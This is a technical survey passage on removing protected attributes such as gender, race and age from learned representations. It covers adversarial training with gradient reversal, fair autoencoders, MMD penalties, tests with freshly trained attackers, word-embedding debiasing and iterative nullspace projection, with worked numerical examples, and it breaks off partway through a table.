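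The goal was for no combination of the other units to predict a unit better than a constant could. This is close to the modern definition of guarding, except that z is one unit of the code and h is the rest. Schmidhuber also ran into the problem of weak adversaries. Suppose one unit is on exactly when two others differ. A linear predictor can't detect this, so nothing pushes the units to remove the redundancy. He found that predictors with hidden layers worked better.

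His experiments used at most 16 different inputs, and training did not always find an independent code. In some, he computed the gradients for the predictors and the code units in a single pass, then updated the predictors' weights by gradient descent and the other weights by gradient ascent. He made the predictors learn ten times faster than the code units, and warned that updating both at once could be unstable.

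Adversaries became popular with generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces artificial images, and a second predicts whether an image is real or artificial. In this report's notation, z indicates whether an image is real, and the first network learns to make z unpredictable. The 2014 paper described predictability minimization as only an addition to some other training goal. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, rejects this description because the contest was the only training criterion in several of his experiments. That description is accurate for fair representations, though, because something besides the adversary has to keep h informative.

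Edwards and Storkey drew directly on domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one kind of data and using it on another. For example, a developer may have many labelled synthetic images but only unlabelled photographs of real scenes. Here z is the domain, synthetic or real. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained an encoder so that a classifier could recognise the objects from h but an adversary could not recognise the domain.

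The theory behind this also uses the H-divergence. Roughly, the error on the new domain is at most the error on the old one, plus the divergence between the two, plus a term that is small only if a single classifier can do well on both. Removing z is supposed to improve accuracy here, since the domain is a nuisance variable. In fairness problems, however, z often helps to predict y, so removing it lowers accuracy.

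### The gradient reversal layer

Ganin and Lempitsky also found a simple way to train the encoder and its adversary together. They place an extra layer, R, between the two and define it by two equations:

R(h) = h

dR/dh = −λI

I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the adversary influences the encoder. When the network computes its output, the first equation applies and the adversary receives h unchanged. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which is how the loss would change with each number and weight. Here the second equation applies, and the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder.

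If increasing the first number in h would raise the adversary's error at a rate of 0.5, ordinary training would make the encoder lower that number to reduce the error. With λ = 1, the layer changes the gradient from 0.5 to −0.5, so the encoder raises the number instead and makes the adversary's task harder. The adversary's weights are on the other side of the layer, so their gradients keep the usual sign and the adversary still learns to predict z.

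The two equations contradict each other, because the derivative of R(h) = h is I, not −λI. Ganin and Lempitsky acknowledge this by calling R a "pseudo-function". The layer automates the sign flips that Schmidhuber had made by hand. It lets one standard training step update every network at once, with no alternation, and takes only a few lines of code in any deep-learning library.

The gradient reversal layer simplifies the code for the min-max problem without making the problem easier to solve. When the adversary is overconfident, its gradients are still close to zero, and reversing them does not make them larger. Ganin and colleagues note that this can happen early in training, when the domains are still very different, and that a substitute loss from work on generative adversarial networks would help.

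### A decoder that is given z

In Edwards and Storkey's system, reconstruction and censoring conflict. The decoder receives only h, so it can fully reconstruct a person's features only if h keeps all the traces of z that those features contain. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) avoids much of this conflict by giving the decoder z as a separate input.

Their model assumes that every x arises from two independent sources, z and h. The encoder is probabilistic. For each person it outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, q(h | x, z), and then draws h from it. Training maximises, for each person,

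average of log p(x | h, z) − KL(q(h | x, z) ‖ p(h))

The first term measures how well the decoder can rebuild x from h and z. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's distribution is from a fixed one, p(h), that is the same for everyone. Any information h carries about a person moves their distribution away from p(h) and increases this penalty. Since the decoder already has z, information about z in h increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so the best encoder leaves it out.

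Trained encoders fall well short of this. Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, measured the shortfall on images of handwritten digits, with the digit as z, so that h should contain only the handwriting style. They trained a classifier to predict the digit from h, without letting it influence the encoder:

| Which networks receive z | Digit predicted correctly from h |
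|---|---|
| Neither | 97.1% |
| Decoder only | 84.1% |
| Encoder and decoder | 75.1% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. So telling the decoder z removes the need to store it in h, but most of the information about z stays there anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest this is due to imperfect optimisation and the limits of the networks. When they added an adversary, accuracy fell towards chance. The adversary did little harm to the model if the decoder was given z, but severe harm if it was not, which counts against the original 2015 design. Conditional autoencoders of this kind returned in 2026 as a way to erase concepts from language-model representations.

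### Why a correlation between y and z still leaks

Louizos and colleagues had another reason to expect leakage. If y and z are correlated, an encoder trained without y may discard much of the information needed to predict y, so they included y in training to keep h useful for the task. But a representation that encodes y also encodes the information y carries about z.

In the hiring example from the first section, 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men were qualified. Suppose h contains only one number, which is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for everyone else. An attacker who guesses "man" for every 1 and "woman" for every 0 is right about 60 men and 60 women, or 60% of the 200 applicants, even though h contains information about gender only through y.

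The model treats h and z as independent, but an attacker may still be able to infer z from h. The independence assumption concerns how the data are generated, whereas the attacker sees the h that the encoder produces, whose distribution can differ between the two groups. Giving both groups the same distribution of h requires a direct penalty on the difference, which makes the prediction of y less accurate.

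### Maximum mean discrepancy

The penalty that Louizos and colleagues chose is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how close two vectors are, such as

k(a, b) = exp(−c‖a − b‖²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD = mean k within group 0 + mean k within group 1 − 2 · mean k between the groups

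If members of a group are closer to each other than to members of the other group, the MMD is positive. Equivalently, MMD computes a list of features of h, averages them in each group and takes the squared distance between the two averages. If the only feature were h itself, this would compare group means, much as the 2013 penalty did. The Gaussian kernel above corresponds to infinitely many features, and with unlimited data its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

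The six people in the first section have the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 1, 1 and −2 in the other. Both groups average zero, so a penalty on means is zero. With c = 1, the average kernel value is 0.556 within each group and 0.172 between them, so the MMD is about 0.77. But the MMD depends heavily on c. With c = 0.01, the kernel treats all six people as near neighbours and the MMD drops to 0.00005. The theorem still holds, since the value isn't exactly zero, but a penalty that small would have no practical effect.

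MMD needs no second network, so training does not have to keep two networks in balance. But the kernel is fixed in advance, while an adversary can learn where the groups still differ. Edwards and Storkey thought it unclear when to prefer MMD to an adversary. Wang and colleagues add that the MMD penalty does not extend easily to a continuous z.

Louizos and colleagues tested their model on the three datasets from 2013 and trained two attackers from scratch on h. One was a logistic regression, which is linear, and the other was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find non-linear patterns. On Adult, the 2013 method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the random forest could predict z from its representation. Predicting z from the new model's representation was harder. So on the same data, the best method for fair decisions was not the best for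 removing z. On Heritage Health, where only 15% of patients went to hospital, every method predicted "no" for practically everyone. This satisfies parity trivially, but the random forest still predicted z better than chance.

They also used photographs of 38 people, with identity as y and one of five lighting directions as z. Identification accuracy rose from 78% to 85%, while the linear attacker's accuracy on lighting fell from 96% to 57%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the attacker could still recover much of z. Even partly removing z improved identification, as domain adaptation theory would suggest for a nuisance variable.

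### Matching the adversary to the fairness criterion

The adversary of 2015 pursued parity, and its log-loss was not quite the right measure even for that. Madras, Creager and colleagues returned to the data owner and the vendor in 2018 and distinguished two kinds of vendor, one indifferent to fairness and one that discriminates on purpose. In their system the predictor stands in for the first and the adversary for the second. For parity, Madras and colleagues train the adversary to maximise

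1 − (mean of |ẑ − z| in group 0) − (mean of |ẑ − z| in group 1)

If ẑ is always 0 or 1, each mean is an error rate and the whole expression equals 1 − 2·BER, the bound on discrimination. Like Feldman and colleagues' test, the proof treats a vendor's decisions as guesses about z, so the best adversary scores at least as high as the vendor's gap in acceptance rates.

Log-loss gives every person equal weight, so the larger group dominates, whereas parity gives the two groups equal weight. In the earlier example of 1,000 surgeons, a feature marked 80 of the 146 women and 120 of the 854 men. An adversary that uses the feature improves its average log-loss only from 0.42 to 0.36. But a vendor who accepts the marked people accepts 55% of the women and 14% of the men, and the new score reflects the full 41-point gap. Madras and colleagues concede that this kind of loss is harder to optimize with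 gradient methods.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives y, and its score averages the errors separately within each of the four combinations of y and z. Predicting z from y alone does not improve this score, so h can reveal y without penalty even when y and z are correlated. For equal opportunity, the score uses only the terms for one value of y. On the Adult dataset, the adversary designed for a criterion usually gave the best trade-off between accuracy and that criterion when the permitted gap was small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

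They also tested reuse much more fully than the 2013 work, which had tried only one new task. Using Heritage Health, with age above 70 as z, they trained an encoder for equalized odds, froze it and gave h to new classifiers that had no fairness constraints. The classifiers predicted ten new labels, each for whether a patient had made an insurance claim for a particular condition. On average, their gap in equalized odds was about 20% smaller than that of classifiers trained on the raw data, and they were slightly less accurate. Representations taken from a classifier that had only been penalized for unfair decisions did clearly worse, which supports placing the adversary on h. Still, about four fifths of the gap remained, and the proof doesn't apply to the new labels because it covers equalized odds only for the y used in training.

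## Adversarial removal on text, 2018–2019

Text, unlike the patient records that Madras and colleagues used, does not have one column per feature. Vocabulary, spelling, grammar and choice of subject each reveal a little about a writer's gender, age or race, and a new sentence may contain a revealing word that is rare in the training data. Adversarial training seemed well suited to this problem because nobody has to list the clues in advance. The encoder turns a sentence into one vector h, and the adversary learns which patterns in h reveal the writer's gender, age or race.

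### Removal judged by the adversary's own score

In *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) wanted to remove z for privacy and robustness. The privacy concern was that a phone might send h to a server for processing instead of the message itself, and h could still reveal things about the sender. The robustness concern was that a sentiment classifier trained on many reviews by one person may learn to recognise that person and their usual mood, which does not help it classify other people's reviews.

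"Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations" (Li et al., 2018) used gradient reversal with a separate adversary for each attribute. One of its experiments was on part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. On customer reviews, the accuracy gap between writers over 45 and writers under 35 shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3, and accuracy rose for both groups. On African-American Vernacular English, which was used only for testing, average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.0%, which is good evidence that the method makes the tagger more robust.

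To test privacy, Li and colleagues predicted the star rating of a review, with the writer's gender, age and country as z. After ordinary training, a classifier could predict the country from h 53.4% of the time. With three adversaries this fell to 28.1%, where guessing gives 20%. For gender it fell from 66.9% to 62.5%, almost exactly the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. The rating predictions were as good as before. Li and colleagues concluded that h now hid much of the writers' personal information. But they measured the accuracies after removal with the same adversaries that the encoder had been trained to defeat.

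### An attacker trained afterwards

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) ran the missing check in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a tweet one word at a time and updates a 300-number vector after each word. The final vector is h. The predictor and the adversary are both networks with one hidden layer, and a gradient reversal layer connects the adversary to the encoder.

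They chose two tasks with no inherent connection to demographics: predicting whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and user names first. For z they used race in one collection of tweets, and gender or age in another. The race labels were predicted partly from the words in the tweets, so race is an extreme case in which the language is very revealing. The gender and age labels came from manual checks of 436 users, including their LinkedIn profiles. Each dataset had about 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, and was balanced in both y and z, so a random guess of either was right half the time.

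The test had three steps:

1. Train the encoder, predictor and adversary together.
2. Freeze the encoder and compute h for every tweet.
3. Train an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary to predict z from h, using the same training tweets, and measure its accuracy on the same evaluation tweets.

On the sentiment task, after 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, which looks like perfect removal. The attacker reached 56.0%. In the other settings too the adversary ended up close to 50% and the attacker did clearly better:

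| y | z | Classifier trained directly on tweets to predict z | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The fourth column shows that the encoder picked up race, gender and age even though the data were balanced and the tasks seemed unrelated to them. Elazar and Goldberg found the same in DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emojis. An attacker recovered race from its representations 84.7% of the time.

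On the sentiment task, adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 14.5 points above chance to 6. For gender, accuracy fell only from 10.1 points above chance to 8.5. Elazar and Goldberg considered this the worst case for the attacker, because the attacker trained on the same tweets from which the adversary had tried to remove z. When it trained instead on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, its accuracy on race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

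The 56% accuracy is for a single tweet, and the leak grows with the amount of text. If an attacker had 101 tweets by one person and the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since people repeat themselves, so the actual accuracy would probably be lower.

### Wider, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They widened its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 and varied λ, the weight of the reversed gradient, between 0.5 and 5. They also trained several adversaries at once from different random starting points, hoping that each would attack a different aspect of h. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in the best run of each kind, where y is sentiment for race and mention for gender and age.

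| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Best wider layer | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Best ensemble | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These figures slightly overstate how well the methods work, because each is the lowest of several. The individual runs were erratic. For age, 500 hidden units helped, but with 5,000 the attacker scored 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. With λ = 5 the sentiment predictor never got beyond 50%, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Combining the methods brought no further gain.

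The results were worse on unbalanced data, which Elazar and Goldberg built to imitate a hiring dataset in which most of the successful candidates are men. They kept the two values of y equally common but skewed the groups within each, for example to 80% and 20%. Race then helps predict sentiment, so training the encoder to predict sentiment encourages it to retain information about race. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, because on unbalanced data it could score well by inferring sentiment from h and guessing race from sentiment. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with the standard adversary. Wider adversaries and larger λ made the leak worse. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy also dropped, from 76.8% with one adversary to 71.5%.

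### Where the leak was

An LSTM encoder consists of a table of word vectors (the embeddings) and a recurrent network that processes them. To find out which one leaked, Elazar and Goldberg swapped the parts of two encoders, a leaky one trained without an adversary and a better guarded one trained against five. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy on the leaky recurrent network with the guarded embeddings, and 59.3% on the guarded network with the leaky embeddings, so most of the leak came from the recurrent network. The swap is a rough test, since the parts had not been trained together, and 67.8% is higher than the 64.5% for the fully leaky encoder. But both hybrids still predicted sentiment about as well as the original encoders, so the parts were at least compatible.

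The embeddings contributed less but are easier to inspect. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the adversarial training ten times, trained an attacker each time, and collected the 946 tweets on which at least nine attackers agreed. The attackers classified 776 of them correctly. Many contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", or phrases such as "Going over Bae house", which are revealing but not the most obvious clues. The words in the consistently classified tweets were also rarer in the training data than the words in tweets that split the attackers evenly. This is probably because the encoder updates a word's vector only when the word appears, so it has few chances to neutralise a rare one.

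They also showed that overfitting alone did not explain the failure. An attacker trained and tested entirely within the training data scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. It should have scored about 50% if the encoder and adversary had cleaned those tweets perfectly and failed only on new ones, so h still contained the information even for the training tweets.

### Why a beaten adversary proves little

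The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, so the gap between them can't be due to a more powerful model. The attacker can be trained for any length of time on a fixed h, whereas the adversary has to adapt to an h that changes with every update. The encoder only has to beat the adversary in its current state.

Besides swapping the two groups' positions in h, the encoder can move the information about gender from a component of h that the adversary uses to one it doesn't. The adversary's accuracy then falls to 50%, but a new classifier trained on the final h will still predict gender from whichever component encodes it.

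Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, found a much larger gap a few months later. They studied systems that rewrite a review with a different sentiment, which most researchers built by removing the original sentiment from h and giving the decoder the new one. With the strongest adversarial weight they tried, the adversary's accuracy on sentiment fell to 51.9%, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished h, reached 85.2%. At a moderate weight, the new classifier did slightly better than it did with no adversary. Their own system rewrote text well without an adversary, so removal was not necessary for this purpose.

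In *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018), Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen also separated the two roles. They trained the main classifier, froze it, and only then trained the attacker that measured privacy, even when the adversary had been an identical network. They warned that one attacker's failure does not prove that h is safe. One of their defences needs no labels for z, unlike the methods of Zemel and colleagues and of Edwards and Storkey. Its adversary tries to reconstruct the whole text from h, letter by letter, so the encoder learns to hide anything the task does not need.

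### Whether the leak carries over to new people

An attacker may pick up real signs of gender or quirks of one collection of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) distinguished three kinds of correlation between text and demographic attributes. Some are prevalent, such as the link between the phrase "as a mother" and gender. Others hold only in a particular sample. For example, a word like "bling" may go with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The third kind arises by coincidence in a finite dataset.

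They repeated the gender and age experiments on the mention task and tested the attackers on other data. After adversarial training, the attacker correctly predicted gender 53.7% of the time and age 53.5% of the time on tweets from the original collection by people not in the training data. Both results were significantly above chance. On newly collected tweets by 100 other authors, its accuracy for gender was 52.6%, which was not significantly above chance. On hotel reviews and other social media, it was at chance for both attributes. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%.

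More surprisingly, the attackers also failed to transfer to other datasets when the encoder was trained without an adversary. They predicted age with 67.9% accuracy on the original collection, but only 50% to 51% on blogs, reviews and other social media. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leak reflected spurious correlations in one sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new ones. The original experiments therefore could not establish whether the encoder was biased or whether adversarial training was a good remedy. The leaked clues were also not obvious to human readers. When 28 volunteers rated the gender of the people who wrote ten tweets that the attackers had classified with the most confidence, their ratings for men and women did not differ significantly.

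This is a serious objection to treating any above-chance score as evidence of social bias, but it does not show that adversarial training works. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as orthogonal to the 2018 paper's main finding, that adversarial training does not always remove z. They did not test race, where the leak was larger. Their test also moves a trained attacker to new data, which a real eavesdropper may not have to do. As Coavoux and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the encoder can build a training set from any text whose authors' attributes they know. An attacker trained on labelled blogs might do much better on blogs than one trained on tweets.

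What a classifier actually learns has remained a problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's own features, but the trained probe still put some weight on other features.

### Guarded representations and fair decisions

Elazar and Goldberg introduced the terms "leaked" and "guarded", which the field still uses. An attribute z is leaked if someone can train a classifier to predict it from h with better than chance accuracy, and guarded otherwise. Their definition does not specify a family of classifiers, though they tested for leakage with one small neural network. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) restricted the definition to linear classifiers, calling z "linearly guarded" when no linear classifier beats guessing the majority class. Ravfogel and colleagues later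 replaced accuracy with a measure of information, and *LEACE* extended the idea to other losses.

In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argued that on their balanced data a guarded z guarantees statistical parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. They were right about parity but wrong about the other two. Suppose h is a single number that equals the correct label y for everyone in group A and is a coin toss for everyone in group B. Half of each group gets a 1, so h reveals nothing about z. But the best prediction of y from h is h itself, which identifies everyone with y = 1 in group A and only half of those in group B. The proof shows that the groups' rates are equal when summed over the two values of y, then treats them as equal for each value.

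Later work on ensembles showed that the reverse can happen too, with decisions becoming fairer while z stays exposed. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, suspected that the adversaries in an ensemble all learn much the same thing, since only their random starting weights differ. They added a penalty

L_diff = λ_diff · Σ_{i≠j} ‖A_iᵀ A_j‖²

where A_i holds the outputs of adversary i's hidden layers for a batch of tweets. The penalty is zero when the features that different adversaries compute are orthogonal, so it pushes them to find different traces of z. They used the same race-labelled tweets with an 80/20 skew in training and a balanced test set. The encoder was a frozen DeepMoji followed by two trainable layers, and the attacker was linear.

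| Method | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap (points) | Race predicted from h | Race predicted from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |

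Using diverse adversaries reduced the TPR gap by about a third compared with a single adversary, and the results varied about half as much between runs. But it barely reduced leakage from h, from which a linear attacker could still predict race correctly about 84% of the time. The TPR gap can shrink without h leaking much less because the final classifier uses only some of the information in h, while an attacker can use all of it. Iterative nullspace projection, a linear post-hoc method, reduced leakage from h much more but left a large TPR gap. Han and colleagues said that none of the methods provided meaningful privacy, and attributed this partly to the frozen encoder.

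### The fresh attacker as a rule

Elazar and Goldberg concluded that researchers should never trust the adversary's score during training and should verify the result with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. Researchers still follow this advice, often with several attackers instead of one. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a tree-based model and three neural networks as attackers on held-out representations of tabular data and chest X-rays. They report that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information properly. They suspect that earlier researchers credited some benefits to removal when their methods had not removed the information.

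*Vectors Are Not Neutral*, by Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), applied the rule to a large language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that summarises hospital records. They used gradient reversal to remove the patient's recorded race from the vector at the last word of the prompt. A fresh linear attacker scored 20.3% on that vector, where chance was 20% because there were five equally common groups. Without adversarial training, the score was about 23%. The attacker still scored about 32% on the average of the vectors at all the prompt's words, which a hospital might equally well store for searching. The result also depended on when they stopped training, since the attacker's score on the targeted vector was close to chance after 1,200 steps but back at 22.7% after 2,000 steps of the same run. A check is therefore valid only for the exact vector and model version tested.

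## From gender directions to nullspace projection, 2016–2020

Adversarial training requires training the encoder, but many developers in the 2010s instead downloaded a word embedding, a table with one vector per word, computed from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Here h is a word's vector, and removing gender means editing the finished table.

### A direction for gender

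In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular embedding trained on Google News, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Differences between these vectors often correspond to relationships between words. For example, man − woman is close to king − queen, but it is also close to computer programmer − homemaker. A search engine that used this embedding to look for a computer science student could rank John's web page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the name.

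Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a single direction in the table that corresponds to gender. One pair of words gives a noisy estimate, partly because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. So they took ten pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, computed the ten differences, and used principal component analysis to find the direction that best fits all of them. This direction, a vector g of length 1, explained most of the variation in the differences. The number h·g measures how far a word leans towards one gender, and the edit removes that part of the vector and rescales the rest to length 1:

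h_new = (h − (h·g)g) / ‖h − (h·g)g‖

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, with she = (0.8, 0.6), he = (−0.8, 0.6) and nurse = (0.6, 0.8). The difference between she and he lies along the first axis, so the gender direction is g = (1, 0). The similarity of two words is the inner product of their vectors, which is 0.96 for nurse and she and 0 for nurse and he. The edit sets the first number of nurse to 0 and rescales the result from (0, 0.8) to (0, 1). Its similarity to each pronoun is now 0.6.

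They applied this edit only to words that should be neutral, so words like "queen" and "brother" kept their gender. To identify gender-specific words, they picked 218 using dictionary definitions, then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words. A second step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differed only along g. Without this step, "babysit" would still be closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", even after losing its own gender component.

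To test the result, they generated the 150 best analogies to she–he and asked ten people to judge each one. A majority rated 19% of the analogies as stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

Analogies are a questionable measure of bias, though. As Bolukbasi and colleagues note in an appendix, the usual method of solving them excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, so it can never produce "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, accept that embeddings contain human biases but argue that analogies have exaggerated some biases that may not exist and perhaps hidden others.

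The idea of removing gender from an embedding had appeared a year earlier on a blog. Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, trained an embedding on about 14 million reviews of university teachers and, as Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge, proposed removing one dimension for each gendered pair of words. He wanted to remove gender from every word. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) found that keeping gender in words like "she" can increase gender bias in a classifier that uses the embedding, because these words give the classifier a clear signal. The paper also tested the alternative of projecting all words off the gender direction, which makes the vectors of "he" and "she" identical.

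### Recovering gender from the cleaned vectors

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that these edits mostly hide gender. After the projection, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it's still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

For 327 occupations, the average size of the component along the gender direction g was only 0.08. If two words both have a component of 0.08, the gender direction contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 to their similarity, so removing it hardly affects which words are neighbours. The share can be much larger for words with little else in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. They knew about such indirect associations and reported some improvement, but did not measure how many remained overall.

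Gonen and Goldberg did. They examined the 2016 embedding and another from 2018, whose developers had trained it to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could drop that number. They first set aside words that are gendered by definition. The label z for each remaining word was the gender it had leaned towards before the cleaning, measured along the difference between he and she. They then ran three kinds of test:

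- They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and let a standard algorithm sort them into two clusters without seeing z.
- They trained a classifier to predict z for 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others.
- They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this count with the word's own original leaning.

| Test | 2016 method, before | After | 2018 method, before | After |
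|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match z | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy in predicting z | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can indicate how strongly a word is associated with a gender, but that the association doesn't depend on that direction. They were less worried about offensive analogies than about a hiring model that learns to prefer some male-leaning words from past CVs and then favors other male-leaning words too. The classifier test imitates this situation, and the classifier succeeded on words that weren't in its training data.

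It is less clear how much of the remaining signal is stereotype. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours in any sensible embedding because the jobs are similar, and the tests can't separate this similarity from associations that exist only because of gender. They therefore show that z is recoverable, which is what matters for erasure, but not that every trace of it is unfair. The classifier was also non-linear, so its success doesn't show whether a linear model could recover z too.

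There was also a theoretical argument for projection. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, for a large class of embeddings, projecting out a subspace is under certain conditions equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. This is compatible with Gonen and Goldberg's results if the subspace must contain all the relevant directions and the ten hand-picked pairs missed many of them.

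Another assumption was that gender lies in a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, named this the linear subspace hypothesis and tested it with a non-linear version of the 2016 method, which worked no better than the original. This result only weakly supports linearity because, as *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) points out, the effectiveness of the original method was in doubt.

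### Nullspaces and privacy

The next step was to learn the directions from data, using the nullspace of a linear classifier. A linear classifier with weights w gives each person the score w·h, and its nullspace contains all the vectors whose score is zero. Moving h along any direction in the nullspace therefore doesn't change the score.

Xu, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Cleaning the Null Space*, had already used nullspaces for privacy. Their setting was a company that needs its clients' data to predict y but should not be able to infer a confidential z. If the first step of the company's predictor is linear, one can delete everything that this step ignores and leave the prediction of y unchanged. In a companion paper, *Enhancing the Privacy of Predictors*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with y = x₁ − x₂ and z = x₁ + 2x₂:

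| x | y | z | Cleaned x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | (1, −1) |
| (4, 2) | 2 | 8 | (1, −1) |
| (5, 1) | 4 | 7 | (2, −2) |

Moving along the direction (1, 1) doesn't change the prediction, so the cleaning removes that direction. Subtracting the second number from the first still gives the correct y, but the first two people now have the same numbers, so nobody can tell which has z = 5 and which has z = 8.

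Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the cleaning method and trains on cleaned data. On one dataset with a single task label and five confidential ones, they counted how often predictions of z from the cleaned vector were worse than a prediction from the average vector. This happened in 81.8% of test cases without the attack and in 51.0% with it. A second weakness is that the method leaves in place anything that helps predict y, so if a hiring model relies on gender, cleaning its nullspace preserves gender.

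### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues turned this around and kept only what a classifier of z ignores. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from h.
2. Project every h onto the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the larger group.

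If z has two values, the classifier has one weight vector w, and the projection matrix is

P_w = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

Multiplying h by this matrix subtracts the part of h that lies along w. With w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the score is 10 and wᵀw is 25, so the projection subtracts 10/25 of w and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The score becomes 0 for every h, so the classifier makes the same prediction for everybody. If z has more than two values, the classifier has one weight vector per value, and the projection removes every direction in the span of these vectors.

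After n rounds, the eraser is the product of all the projections:

P = P_n ··· P_2 P_1

In general, a product of projections need not be a projection, because a later one can bring back part of what an earlier one removed. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen here, as long as the loss is convex and each classifier starts training with zero weights. Each training step then adds some multiple of a training vector to the weights. After the first round, all training vectors are at right angles to w₁, so any sum of them is too, and w₂ must be at right angles to w₁. The order of the projections therefore doesn't matter, and the product simplifies to

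P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ/(w₁ᵀw₁) − … − w_nw_nᵀ/(w_nᵀw_n)

In practice they recompute P from all the collected directions after each round, which avoids accumulating rounding errors and gives a valid projection even if these conditions fail.

Here are two rounds on an invented example with four people. The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups.

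| Person | h | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
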